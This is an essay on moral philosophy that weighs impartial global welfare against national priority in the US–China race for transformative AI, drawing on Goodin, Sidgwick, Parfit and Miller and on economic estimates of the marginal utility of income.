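# Impartial Welfare and National Priority in Transformative AI

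## What the question is and what an impartial answer must compare

The ethics of national advantage in artificial intelligence involves a conflict between impartialism and national priority. Impartialism is the view that each person's interests count equally in moral reasoning, whatever their nationality. A state practises national priority when it gives more weight to its own citizens' interests than to equal interests of foreigners. Philosophers have long debated this conflict in relation to aid, trade and immigration. AI raises a possibility that was mostly absent from those debates, which is that one country's success might let it decide what happens to everybody else.

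The American government states its aim in national terms. On AI.gov, under the heading *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the administration says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". It promises that "our Nation will win" and that victory will bring a golden age for the American people.

Someone in Kenya or Peru may fairly ask why she should prefer American AGI to Chinese AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people). The online forum post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, whose title refers to the Chinese Communist Party and the US government, raises this question from the position of someone who is "neither an American citizen nor a Chinese citizen". It asks what life would be like for a non-citizen under each system, and whether anyone has written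 down a justification for preferring the American one. An American can at least see what her country's victory offers her, but an argument meant to persuade a Kenyan needs a further premise about what the winner would do for Kenyans.

Chinese leaders describe their aim differently. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and objected to "placing one country's security over that of others" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). Four months later, he called for an "equality-based and orderly multipolar world" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*).

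China's domestic plans have a different tone. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation of the national plan, names the rejuvenation of the Chinese nation as a goal and calls for China to "secure strategic initiative in fierce international competition". MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) records a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to support that effort. Even Xi's conference language concerns equality among states, whereas impartialism counts people. If every state had an equal say, one Icelander would carry as much weight as more than three thousand Indians.

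### Three ways of counting people equally

Impartialists agree on equal weight and disagree about what to do with the weights.

Utilitarians add them up. Their measure is expected global welfare: the welfare of everyone affected in each possible outcome, weighted by that outcome's probability and summed. With invented figures, a choice between two AI policies might look like this:

Race for sole control: (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 10) = 55  
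Agree on shared control: (0.9 × 70) + (0.1 × 10) = 64

Racing has the best possible outcome, a world worth 100, but it ranks second because it goes badly half the time. If its chance of going well were above 60 percent, it would rank first. So two people who both count everyone equally can disagree about racing because they estimate that chance differently.

Prioritarianism is the view that a given gain in welfare matters more, morally, the worse off its recipient is. If, for example, moral value is the square root of welfare, raising one person's welfare from 1 to 4 adds 1 unit of value, while raising another's from 100 to 103 adds about 0.15. People often confuse this view with diminishing marginal utility, the tendency of extra income to add less welfare the richer its recipient is. Utilitarians accept that empirical claim too, but prioritarians give more moral weight to welfare gains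 for the worse off, and would do so even if extra income added the same welfare for everyone.

Contractualists start by asking whether each person affected could accept the principle behind a policy, rather than by adding up everyone's gains and losses. Small gains to many people therefore do not automatically outweigh a large loss to one. The international version uses a global original position, a thought experiment in which people choose rules for the world without knowing which country they belong to.

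The three views can disagree about AI. An AI boom might double incomes in rich countries and ruin the garment workers of a poor one. A utilitarian could approve if the boom were big enough, and a prioritarian would need a bigger boom. A contractualist would ask what the garment workers get in return. None of the three would give the workers' claims less weight because of their nationality.

### How large a lead might be

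Transformative AI means AI that changes the world economy and the balance of power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that AI would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution", according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026), and Xi, speaking in Shanghai, grouped it with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think AGI could match or exceed the Industrial Revolution, though they acknowledge that sceptics expect slow procurement and production to hold the change back.

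A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world, whether or not it does so. Rendall and colleagues describe the emergence of such an advantage as a move from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, to hierarchy. The usual explanation is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build better ones again, until a small early lead has become a very large one. The leader's systems might then locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or intercept every missile the rival fired, so that the rival's nuclear weapons would no longer deter. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if superintelligence supported them. Others expect espionage to close any gap quickly. Nobody knows how likely a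 decisive advantage is, but the impartial argument depends only on the chance being large enough to plan for.

Unipolar control is an outcome in which one state, or one bloc acting as a unit, holds such an advantage. Under shared control, several independent powers, or a joint institution, can each check the use of transformative AI. The number of states in the controlling group matters less than whether anyone outside it can block its decisions. The entente strategy is a plan for a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI and use it to shape the world order. It would therefore produce unipolar control if the coalition's lead were decisive and its members acted as one.

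### Three strengths of national priority

In its mildest form, the claim that a government should put its own citizens first means that it should serve them first within fair rules. For example, in the June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools. An impartialist can welcome this as a sensible division of labour among governments, because better defences for Nebraska's hospitals don't leave Kenya's worse off.

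A stronger claim is that citizens deserve extra weight when their interests conflict with those of foreigners. Suppose a policy benefits citizens by 10 and harms foreigners by 15. If everyone's welfare counts equally, the policy does a net harm of 5. A government that gives its citizens double weight would count the benefit as 20, find a net gain of 5, and adopt the policy.

The claim that a state may seek a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else is stronger still, and it differs in kind from the claim that a state may give its citizens extra weight. A government could count a citizen's welfare five times as much as a foreigner's without wanting to dominate anyone, while one that counted all people equally could pursue dominance because it sincerely believed it would use the power well. An argument against seeking world dominance may therefore not rule out ordinary service to citizens,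 or even giving them some extra weight.

It is unclear which of these the United States is pursuing. In explaining *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the administration says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap the economic and security benefits. A country could win that contest, as a firm wins a market, without being able to dominate the world. But Rendall and colleagues also quote Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. Those statements are closer to seeking a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

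### Sharing the gains and sharing control

A state can share the gains from AI without sharing control of it. The gains are the income, medicines and services that AI makes possible. Control is the power to decide what the most capable systems do, who may use them and on what terms, and when to switch them off.

American export policy is a clear case of sharing products while keeping control. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) argues that selling American AI abroad will strengthen ties with allies, spread US standards and "maintain technological dominance". Foreign buyers may benefit greatly, but they get no share of control. The president has been blunt about joint control, declaring that the United States will keep racing to become the undisputed leader in AI (Datoc, 2026, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial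 intelligence*).

The Chinese offer is more generous in its wording. Xinhua's *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明* (2026), the chair's statement from the Shanghai conference, calls for weighing national interests together with global well-being. It lists the uneven distribution of resources and the unfair distribution of power as separate problems, which is the distinction drawn here. The concrete promises mostly concern resources. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in training and seminar programmes over five years, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. The new World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, is open to all states and exists to help poorer countries catch up. The chair's statement contains no provision for the organization to inspect or restrain any member's AI, including China's.

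People keep what they learn from training even if the donor later withdraws support, but they can lose access to a model that runs on someone else's servers. Whoever controls the model can withdraw access or change its price, and those who depend on it have little recourse. Control also carries the risk of lock-in, in which values or institutions become fixed in a way that later generations cannot undo. A bad division of income, by contrast, can usually be corrected later, as long as somebody still has the power to correct it.

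### The argument in five steps

The impartial case against a state seeking a decisive lead combines five claims. A defender of national priority can reject any of them, but rejecting each one has a different drawback.

1. Equal weight. A harm to a foreigner matters as much as the same harm to a citizen, so "good for our people" does not settle whether a policy is right. The defender can reply that citizens share institutions, pay for them and answer to the same laws, and that this creates special duties. But the reply has to come with a number, or at least a limit. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's people. If a policy affects everyone to the same degree, an American government would have to count each citizen more than twenty times over before its citizens together outweighed the rest of humanity. Moderate national priority does not get anywhere near that.

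2. The value of gains. An extra unit of income usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and most of the world's poor live outside the United States. Spreading the gains widely should therefore produce more welfare than concentrating them there. Here the defender can accept equal weight and dispute the economics. Perhaps a leader that keeps its rewards innovates faster, and cheap AI then reaches poor countries through trade. That would have to show up in what poor countries actually receive. In the forum discussion, one commenter expected a Chinese AGI to spread wealth more evenly and another answered that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism". Both were mainly talking about wealth inside China and the United States, which leaves the Kenyan's question open.

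3. The choice of who controls. People who did not know their nationality would hesitate to give one country decisive power, since each would probably turn out to be a foreigner to it. A defender may say that shared control would be worse for everyone, through deadlock or war, or that it is not on offer. One of the forum's commenters sharpened this by denying that anyone really chooses between American AGI and Chinese AGI. The practical choice, on this account, is more like whether China gets there 6 to 12 months after the United States or 3 to 6 months after. If that is right, a policy that buys a few months has to earn its costs by what those months make possible.

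4. The record and trustworthiness of leaders. A power's benevolence is how much weight it in fact gives to the interests of people outside it, shown in what it does. The impartialist claims that neither past conduct nor a leader's good opinion of itself justifies trusting it with everyone's future. The natural reply is comparative: no power is a saint, but one may be much safer than its rivals. Commenters pointed to American courts, elections and a free press, and to Chinese repression in Xinjiang and Hong Kong. This reply is serious, because an impartialist who accepts it may have to support the better power's lead. Much of the evidence, however, concerns how governments treat people under their own rule. A state can be decent at home and careless abroad, and a third-country citizen needs to know about the second.

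5. Survival. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race: a rival may overtake the country that started it, the contest may trigger a war, and humanity may lose control of AI altogether. The last two would harm people who never had a vote on racing. Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a central moral concern because so many lives may lie there, makes extinction count for far more. A defender can answer that someone will build the technology anyway and that a careful leader with time in hand is the safest builder, or that a future under a tyrant's locked-in values would be nearly as bad as none. Several forum commenters thought American laboratories took the danger more seriously than Chinese ones. The public positions of the two presidents no longer fit that picture well. Xi wants AI to remain "always under human control", while Trump, as The Straits Times reports,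 repeated at the UN that AI safety warnings are a hoax, adding that law enforcement would rein in the industry if needed. Speeches are weak evidence of what laboratories do. Still, someone who defends an American lead on grounds of caution now has to show the caution in American practice.

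## Why equal weight still lets states look after their own citizens

An impartialist can accept a government that spends nearly all its time and money on its own people, as long as she has a reason that doesn't depend on those people mattering more than anyone else. In *Outsiders*, Peter Singer suggests testing any kind of favouritism by asking whether we could defend it from a standpoint that counts everybody equally.

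Favouring one's own children passes this test. In the early Israeli kibbutzim (collective settlements), the more radical communities raised all children together and frowned on parents who showed special love for their own, but mothers still crept into the nursery at night to hold them. Suppressing such love would take constant pressure, and the children would probably do worse without it. Favouring one's own race fails the test, because racial loyalty has led to terrible crimes and done little good. Many people have felt it as strongly as family feeling, but the history of desegregation in the American South suggests that people can unlearn much of it. Patriotism may feel natural too, but an impartialist still has to ask what good it does.

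### From everyone's duty to one government's job

The political philosopher Robert Goodin gives the standard impartial answer in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988). He begins with duties that everyone owes to everyone, such as helping people in danger. Suppose a swimmer is drowning off a crowded beach. Everyone there has a duty to help, but if hundreds of people dive in, they will get in one another's way and several may drown. If the beach has a lifeguard, she should go, and the others should stay out of the water unless she is clearly failing. Her appointment gives her a duty that nobody else on the beach has, but it is only the general duty of rescue assigned to her, and it doesn't require her to think this swimmer's life is worth more than another's.

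Dividing up the work helps because specialists do it better, nobody can keep track of every case at once, and some procedures, such as trials, need each person to have an advocate. In a hospital with a hundred doctors and a hundred patients, the patients would do much better with one doctor each than if every doctor spent a hundredth of her time on each patient, even though some doctors are better than others.

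Goodin thinks of states in the same way. Everyone has duties to Kenyans and Peruvians, but Kenya's government carries out most of the duties to Kenyans, and Peru's most of those to Peruvians. This division of responsibility is largely an accident of history, but it can still be worth keeping as long as each government does its job.

This account supports concentrating effort on citizens, but a government would need another argument to give their interests extra weight. A doctor who spends all her hours on her own patients doesn't believe that their pain matters more than other people's, and it would be wrong for her to take oxygen from another ward to make them more comfortable.

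Goodin argues that a state is responsible for its citizens even when supporting them is expensive. Many people would give a simpler explanation of why states look after their own, which is that citizens pay into a common fund and so may draw from it. Goodin replies that this picks out the wrong people. Guest workers who contributed for years would qualify, while people born with disabilities so severe that they will always cost more than they contribute would not. Most of us think a state must care for those citizens anyway.

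### When the assigned protector can't protect

Goodin holds that if some states have charge of far more people than they can afford to look after, resources should move to them. Singer thinks this requirement leaves little of the efficiency argument for helping compatriots first. He points out that $1,000 was three times the average annual income in some countries, while in a rich country it would barely keep a family for a month. Efficiency therefore gives people in rich countries a reason to help abroad. Singer grants that inequality inside a country can do special damage, for instance by undermining political equality, but he thinks reducing absolute poverty abroad is more urgent.

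Goodin himself concludes that in the present world, putting compatriots first is often, and perhaps ordinarily, wrong. Helena de Bres (2011), in *What's Special about the State?*, finds "ordinarily" too strong because states can't carry out their basic functions without some continuing favouritism. Anyone who thinks the state system is worth keeping should therefore reform how much priority citizens get and for what. That seems right for a health ministry's daily work, but it doesn't answer Singer's argument about a rich state's surplus, since Norway could keep every clinic open and still send more money abroad.

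People whom no state protects raise a different problem. Goodin compares refugees to a hospital patient who has not been assigned a doctor and so becomes the responsibility of the whole medical staff. No particular state has to take a particular refugee, he argues, but states together must find her a home. He also draws on legal ethics, where a lawyer may fight single-mindedly for her client because the other side has a lawyer too. By the same reasoning, a state does wrong if it presses its citizens' claims hard against people who have no advocate.

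Goodin had refugees in mind, but he also counts people as unprotected if their government can't protect them. The Kenyan's government may run decent schools and clinics, but it can do little about a dangerous AI system that another country builds and won't let outsiders inspect. In that respect she and most other people on earth are like the patient without a doctor. A state that gained a decisive strategic advantage would put everyone else in that position, because no other government could shield its people from it. That state's licence to concentrate on its own citizens depended on other governments being able to look after theirs.

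Could the dominant state take over everyone's protection instead? Goodin considers a related objection, that his view implies a poor country should volunteer to become a rich one's colony. He answers that this would follow only if the poor country's people had no strong interest in governing themselves and the colonial power served them rather than exploiting them. He expects at least one of these conditions to fail.

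### Harm that crosses a border

Goodin's starting point was that states must often treat foreigners more carefully than citizens, though discussions of his article usually concentrate on the lifeguard. A government may conscript its citizens or requisition their ships, but it may not do this to foreigners abroad. It may dam a river inside its own territory, even if farmers downstream lose water. It may let factories emit fumes that damage its citizens' health and property, and it may limit what a manufacturer has to pay the citizens it injures. International law, as Goodin describes it, forbids the last three when the victims live across a border.

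His example of a liability limit is the Price-Anderson Act, which at the time capped American nuclear operators' liability at $560 million. He notes that if a meltdown at the Fermi reactor in Detroit had contaminated Canada, the cap would not have limited the damages owed to Canadians under international law.

This is awkward for anyone who thinks that national ties simply strengthen every duty, because the duty not to harm compatriots should then be stronger than the duty not to harm strangers. One explanation is that citizens share in the benefits. The people who breathe the factory's fumes also benefit from its wages and taxes, and in a democracy they can vote for stricter rules, while the farmer across the border breathes the fumes without any of these advantages.

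Goodin's evidence is legal doctrine, which he treats as a rough guide to moral opinion. States have often ignored that doctrine, but customary law does reflect what many people have judged acceptable over a long period.

The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a legislature limits what AI developers must pay after an accident, hoping to speed up their work. Its own citizens might reasonably accept the limit, since they will get much of the growth. But if one of those developers' systems cripples a bank in Nairobi, the bank's customers are in the same position as the Canadians, and the limit should not bind them. Lax testing rules are like permission to emit fumes, because a government can accept more danger for its own people in return for faster progress but has no right to accept it for Kenyans.

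The comparison is imperfect because fumes do damage every day, whereas an AI race may create only a chance of damage. Canada could also have claimed compensation after a meltdown, but nobody could claim it after human extinction, so any compensation for that risk would have to come beforehand. These differences make the legal remedy weaker for AI, but they don't make imposing the danger any easier to justify.

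### Sidgwick's two ideals

In *The Elements of Politics*, the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick describes two ideals of government. Under the national ideal, a government promotes the interests of a particular group of people who share a nationality, while obeying rules against attacking or encroaching on other states. Under the cosmopolitan ideal, it keeps order in the territory that history has given it, without choosing who may live there or reserving the territory's natural advantages for one part of humanity.

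Sidgwick drew the contrast in a discussion of immigration. He called the cosmopolitan ideal "perhaps the ideal of the future", but he thought it allowed too little for patriotic feeling, which he considered indispensable to social well-being for the time being. He also thought completely free immigration might leave a state without enough cohesion to govern itself. He therefore declined, in the interest of humanity at large, to impose free immigration as an absolute duty on "civilised" states. Sidgwick was defending some nationalism on impartial grounds, as Goodin would a century later.

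Sidgwick wrote that a state's conduct should be judged by the happiness of everyone its actions affect, and that when the interest of one part conflicts with the interest of the whole, the part must give way. He called it "essentially immoral" to hold that a state's paramount end should be its own interest. But he expected such conflicts to be uncommon, because a state usually gains by following international rules when it can expect its neighbours to follow them too.

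If a neighbour's past conduct shows that it won't, Sidgwick allows a wider right of self-protection. A state may forestall an attack it reasonably believes is imminent, and in extreme cases it may end an incorrigible aggressor's independence. (He was also readier than most philosophers now to think that conquest could benefit humanity.) Hawks in Washington or Beijing could quote this passage, but they would need evidence of what the rival has done, not just a general fear of what it might do with better AI. Even the national ideal, which forbids encroachment, allows a government to seek prosperity through AI but not mastery over its neighbours.

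### When every state puts its own citizens first

Reciprocity matters because governments that favor their own citizens can defeat their own purposes, even when they act in good faith. Derek Parfit (1984) illustrates this with two parents who cannot communicate. Each can save her own child from some harm or save the other's child from a somewhat greater harm. Whatever the other parent does, each parent's own child is better off if she saves him. But if both parents save their own, both children suffer the greater harm, even though neither parent was selfish or miscalculated.

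Parfit calls a moral theory "directly collectively self-defeating" if everyone's success in following it causes the aims it gives them to be worse achieved. He says governments face the same problem when they give priority to their own citizens.

In an AI version with invented numbers, states A and B are each about to release a powerful system. If a state tested its system for another year, its own citizens would lose 4 from delayed benefits. The testing would also prevent accidents that would harm those citizens by 3 and the other state's citizens by 3. Testing therefore leaves a state's own citizens 1 worse off and the other state's citizens 3 better off. The table shows the results compared with neither state testing.

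| | B tests | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A's citizens +2, B's citizens +2 | A's citizens −1, B's citizens +3 |
| **A releases at once** | A's citizens +3, B's citizens −1 | A's citizens 0, B's citizens 0 |

If B tests, A's citizens get 3 from an immediate release and 2 from testing. If B doesn't test, they get 0 from an immediate release and lose 1 from testing. If A's government puts its own citizens first, it will therefore release immediately whether or not B tests, and B's government will reason the same way. Both populations then get 0, when each would have got 2 if both governments had tested.

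Mild partiality would not have caused this. Testing means a loss of 1 for citizens and a gain of 3 for foreigners, so a government that counts everyone equally tests. A government that gives its own citizens double weight compares a loss of 2 with a gain of 3, and it tests too. It prefers to release at once only if it counts a citizen more than three times as much as a foreigner. This threshold is the foreigners' gain divided by the citizens' loss, so the further AI accidents spread, the more a government can favour its citizens before it falls into this trap.

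A nationalist might reply that a government's duty is to do its best for its own people, and that both governments did so. Parfit accepts this kind of reply from an egoist, whose theory is only about what is rational for each person. He thinks it fails for morality, because on most views morality is a collective code for how we should all act. His argument doesn't assume impartialism, since the complaint against A's policy is that A's own citizens got 0 instead of 2, which a patriot should mind as much as anyone.

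Parfit's remedy is that, in these cases, everyone should ideally give no priority to their own people. If some refuse, each should still drop that priority if enough others will, where "enough" means the smallest group whose members' own people do better than if everyone had stayed partial. Suppose there are ten states, and each state that tests makes its own citizens worse off by 1 but provides benefits worth 3, split evenly among the other nine. If four states test, they break even, since each gains a third from each of the other three. If five test, they come out ahead, even if the remaining states test nothing and still receive the benefits. Cautious states would therefore not have to wait for every state to agree.

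In the two-state case, Parfit's rule doesn't require A to test if A knows that B won't. That is some comfort to an American official who expects China to race regardless, or a Chinese official who expects the same of America. A strict utilitarian would still require A to test, since this does more good than harm even when A tests alone.

Governments also have options that the parents in Parfit's example lack. They can negotiate, inspect and retaliate, and a state that expects others to respond in kind has a purely national reason to test. These options help least when outsiders can't verify the testing, or when a government believes that the first release will decide the contest.

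Parfit doesn't want parents to become impartial. He thinks loving one's children is worth the occasional bad result, even in an extreme case where two families together save two children when they could have saved six. But he thinks governments ought to be able to set national priority aside when doing so would be better for all their citizens.

### Could the tie itself be the reason?

Goodin's account may seem cold to a patriot. Kok-Chor Tan, whom de Bres cites, objects that treating citizenship as merely an administrative device misdescribes its worth, just as it would be crass to value friendship merely for promoting the greater good. In *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?*, Abizadeh and Gilabert (2006) reconstruct an argument by Samuel Scheffler that develops this objection. To value a relationship for its own sake is partly to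 see it as giving you special responsibilities to the other person. We have good reason to value some relationships in this way, so we have good reason to accept the responsibilities without first showing that they benefit humanity. The argument does not require believing that our friends are worth more than strangers.

David Miller extends the thought to nations. Critics often say that nationality is morally arbitrary because nobody chooses where to be born. Miller, in *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, replies that "arbitrary" can mean either unchosen or irrelevant, and that the critics conflate the two. A person born with a disability didn't choose it, yet it is relevant to what she should receive. Miller is right, and an impartialist shouldn't base her argument on the luck of birth.

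Miller also argues that a national identity is a commitment to a group of people whom one expects to return it, and not just a set of shared habits. A Swede who pulls another Swede out of the water first is recognising somebody who would do the same for him. If only pickled herring and IKEA furniture united Swedes, it would be bizarre to rescue a Swede first. The shared commitment also helps people sustain democracy and social justice, which they might not manage as strangers.

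Abizadeh and Gilabert accept that some relationships are valuable for their own sake, but deny that any are valuable unconditionally. Friendship matters because it is part of a good human life, and if everyone's life matters equally, a friendship can't create a duty to wrong other people. A relationship whose purpose is abuse creates no special duties. An innocent relationship may still conflict with duties to outsiders, and then we have to ask how important the relationship is, how badly off the outsiders are, and whether favouring our own would harm the outsiders or only fail to help them.

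Hurka (1997), in *The justification of national partiality*, asks whether the tie between compatriots is more like the tie between family members or the tie between members of a race, and proposes to settle this by finding out which special relations hold within a nation. Brighouse and Swift, in *Legitimate partiality, parents and patriots*, find the family comparison weak. A small child is helpless and needs to know that particular adults will look after her. Most compatriots never meet, and many of the goods that people credit to nationality, such as self-government, come from sharing political institutions. Brighouse and Swift add that national life is just as valuable to foreigners, so a Swede who values it still needs a reason to spend money on Sweden's version instead of helping Kenyans sustain theirs.

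Miller also doubts that most people could live by an impartial morality. Singer answers that in large, diverse and unequal countries, people's natural affection doesn't extend very far among their compatriots either. If weak affection cancelled our duties to foreigners, it would also cancel most of our duties to fellow citizens.

These disagreements are mostly about whom a state should help, and there is much less disagreement about harm. Miller (2005) holds that duties not to harm require strict impartiality, so a state may not violate foreigners' basic rights even to win large benefits for its citizens. Davis (2021), in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, argues that ties between co-nationals give reasons for partiality only in particular contexts or for particular goods. On this view, a tie could justify spending more on a compatriot's schooling without justifying putting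 a foreigner in greater danger.

Nationalists may have to accept limits on national priority even in helping, when a good is important enough. Miller's critic Nils Holtug imagines a society that discovers vitamins which extend life to 400 years and refuses to share them, although it easily could. Miller's theory of global justice requires only that everyone has enough for a decent human life, and people elsewhere already live decent lives of normal length. Miller suggests that the discovery would change our idea of a decent life and so raise the standard of "enough", instead of defending the refusal. If AI research produced such a medicine, his reply would give foreigners a claim to it on nationalist grounds.

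Beaton, Gadomski and colleagues (2021), in *Crisis Nationalism*, test these defences on the COVID-19 pandemic, when rich countries with 14 percent of the world's people secured 53 percent of the most promising vaccines. They conclude that such hoarding goes too far. Even in a crisis, they argue, a state may not favour its own citizens in ways that deny other countries an equivalent chance to obtain life-saving goods, deepen existing injustice, or exploit unfair advantages.

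One defence of national priority starts from coercion. A state forces its citizens to obey its laws, so it must justify its power to them, and this gives it duties of equality to them that it doesn't have to foreigners. The argument works only while foreigners live outside the state's power. A state with unipolar control could coerce foreigners too, and once it did, it would have to justify its power to them for the same reason. Defenders of the argument could reply that only lawful authority creates this duty, but then the state would owe foreigners less because its power over them was unlawful.

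### How much priority this leaves

On all these views, a state may put its own citizens first within fair rules. It may fund its own hospitals, defend its own networks and train its own workers to use AI, as long as it also does its share for people whose governments can't protect them.

Extra weight for citizens is harder to defend. Goodin does not support it, but Scheffler and Miller make a serious case for modest extra weight when a government is distributing benefits. The policy discussed earlier benefits citizens by 10 and leaves foreigners worse off by 15. If foreigners lose only help they would have liked but can live without, a government that gives its citizens double weight might defensibly go ahead. If the loss is poisoned water or wrecked hospitals, even Miller would forbid the policy, however much extra weight citizens get. Many of the harms people abroad fear from an AI race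 are of this second kind.

None of these arguments for partiality justifies seeking a decisive strategic advantage. Being assigned to one beach doesn't entitle a lifeguard to disable the lifeguards on other beaches, and a Swede's loyalty to other Swedes doesn't give Sweden the right to rule Kenya. A state that wants such an advantage has to argue that its control would be better for everyone than the alternatives, which is an impartial claim.

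## What AI gains are worth to rich and poor countries

A state that says its lead in AI would be good for everyone is partly making a claim about money. The income that AI generates will do more good in some hands than in others, and economists have a standard formula for estimating how much more. It treats a person's welfare, U, as depending on her yearly income, c:

U(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η), or U(c) = ln c when η = 1

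Eta (η) is the elasticity of marginal utility, roughly the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when income rises by 1 percent. An extra dollar adds c^(−η) to welfare when it goes to a person with income c. If eta is 0, a dollar does everyone the same amount of good. If eta is 1, a person with twice the income gets half as much good from it.

An American on $80,000 a year earns 40 times as much as a Kenyan on $2,000, so a dollar is worth 40^η times as much to the Kenyan.

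| Eta | Value of an extra dollar to the Kenyan, relative to the American | Value of a 1 percent rise in income to the Kenyan, relative to the American |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 times | the same |
| 1.25 | about 101 times | about 2.5 times |
| 1.5 | about 253 times | about 6.3 times |

The middle column also gives the minimum weight a government must put on its own citizen's welfare to justify favoring her. Suppose the American government could give a dollar to either person. To justify giving it to the American, it must count her welfare at least 40 times as heavily as the Kenyan's if eta is 1, and 253 times as heavily if eta is 1.5. A moderate defender of national priority might accept double weight for citizens, but that would justify keeping the dollar only if the foreigner's income were at least half the American's (at an eta of 1) or 63 percent of it (at 1.5). Moderate national priority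 might therefore justify favoring Americans over Germans, but not over Kenyans.

These figures describe a dollar that could go to either the American or the Kenyan. But much of what AI produces will come as growth within particular economies, and there the right-hand column matters more. A 1 percent rise in income is $800 for the American and $20 for the Kenyan, yet at an eta of 1 both add the same welfare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that AI could affect growth in advanced economies more than twice as much as in low-income countries. If AI raised the American's income by 2 percent and the Kenyan's by 1 percent, the American would gain more welfare unless eta were above about 1.19. An impartialist has no reason to regret the American's gain, but will point out that moving some of those dollars to Kenya would do far more good.

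### How economists estimate eta

Britain's Treasury uses eta to compare benefits to richer and poorer people, and benefits now with benefits to a richer future population. Freeman and Groom (2026) assessed the evidence for it in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*.

One method infers eta from income tax rates by assuming that the government sets them so that everyone gives up the same amount of welfare. The steepness of British tax rates then implies an eta of about 1.5. But governments also consider revenue, avoidance and votes when they set taxes, so they may not be aiming for equal sacrifice. A second method measures how far people shift their spending between years when interest rates change, and gives about 1.6. A third uses insurance purchases and gives about 2.2, though people also buy insurance because they misjudge risks or because a contract suits them.

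Happiness surveys measure something closer to welfare itself. Researchers ask people how satisfied they are and estimate how quickly satisfaction levels off as income rises. This gives about 1.3 for Britain. *The Marginal Utility of Income* applied the method to six surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005, and every estimate fell between 1.19 and 1.34. That range is probably the most useful for comparing Americans with Kenyans, since the other figures come from people inside one rich country. This comparison requires a given satisfaction score to mean the same thing in both countries.

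Freeman and Groom put the likely British range at 1 to 1.5 and recommend 1.25, which makes a dollar worth about 100 times as much to the Kenyan. Estimates based on foreign aid can fall below 1. In *International inequity aversion and the social cost of carbon*, Tol used the aid that rich countries gave between 1965 and 2005 and found that these countries were averse to inequality and became more so. But aid budgets show what donor governments chose to do, so a low estimate based on them is weak evidence that a dollar does little for the person who receives it.

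Hammitt (2026) warns that no objective method exists for comparing one person's wellbeing with another's, so choosing a weight requires judgement. That is a good reason to distrust the difference between, say, 101 and 130, but a much weaker reason to doubt the direction of the comparison. The ratio between our two people would fall to 2 only if eta were about 0.19, far below any estimate based on taxes, saving, insurance or happiness surveys.

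### Weighting welfare as well as income

Eta only describes how much welfare a dollar buys. Prioritarians also weight the welfare itself, so for them the moral value of an extra dollar is

(weight on a gain in welfare at the recipient's level) × c^(−η)

To combine the two parts, let eta be 1 and measure welfare from an income of $500, so that U = ln(c/500). The Kenyan's welfare is then about 1.4 and the American's about 5.1. If moral value is again the square root of welfare, a unit of welfare counts about 1.9 times as much when the Kenyan gets it. Since a dollar already gives her 40 times as much welfare as it gives the American, its moral value is about 77 times as great when she gets it. This result depends on the zero point chosen for welfare, which income surveys cannot determine. With a zero point of $1,000, the ratio is about 101.

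Acland and Greenberg, in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, call the weights that come from eta "utility-weights" and distinguish them from any weight for moral concern. Evidence about behaviour or happiness can bear on utility-weights, but someone could accept all of it and still reject the extra moral weight.

Britain's tax rates may be steep partly because voters already think the poor should come first. A prioritarian who estimates eta (how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer) from those rates, and then gives extra weight to the poor, may be counting the same moral concern twice. She would do better to estimate eta from happiness surveys.

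The two weights can also favour different people. Suppose a rich man in constant pain is worse off overall than a poor woman who is healthy and content. An extra dollar does very little for him, so weighting by eta favours giving it to her. But a prioritarian gives more weight to relieving his pain than to an equal gain in welfare for her. AI may produce medicines as well as income, so a prioritarian can't rank people by income alone.

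### What rich countries' aid implies

*Why World Redistribution Fails* (Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki, 2002) examines how much weight rich states put on foreigners by working out what a government that ignored borders would do. It models a single income tax for 118 countries with about 93 percent of the world's people. The tax would take 62 percent of each extra dollar earned and pay everyone $3,112 a year, more than the average income in 73 of the countries. The United States would have sent $16,432 per American abroad, compared with the $33 per American it actually gave in 1998.

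The economists then asked how much weight foreigners' welfare would need for the actual level of aid to be optimal. On average, a foreigner counted 16 percent as much as an American. The figure was 0.35 percent for an Indian and 0.05 percent for an Ethiopian.

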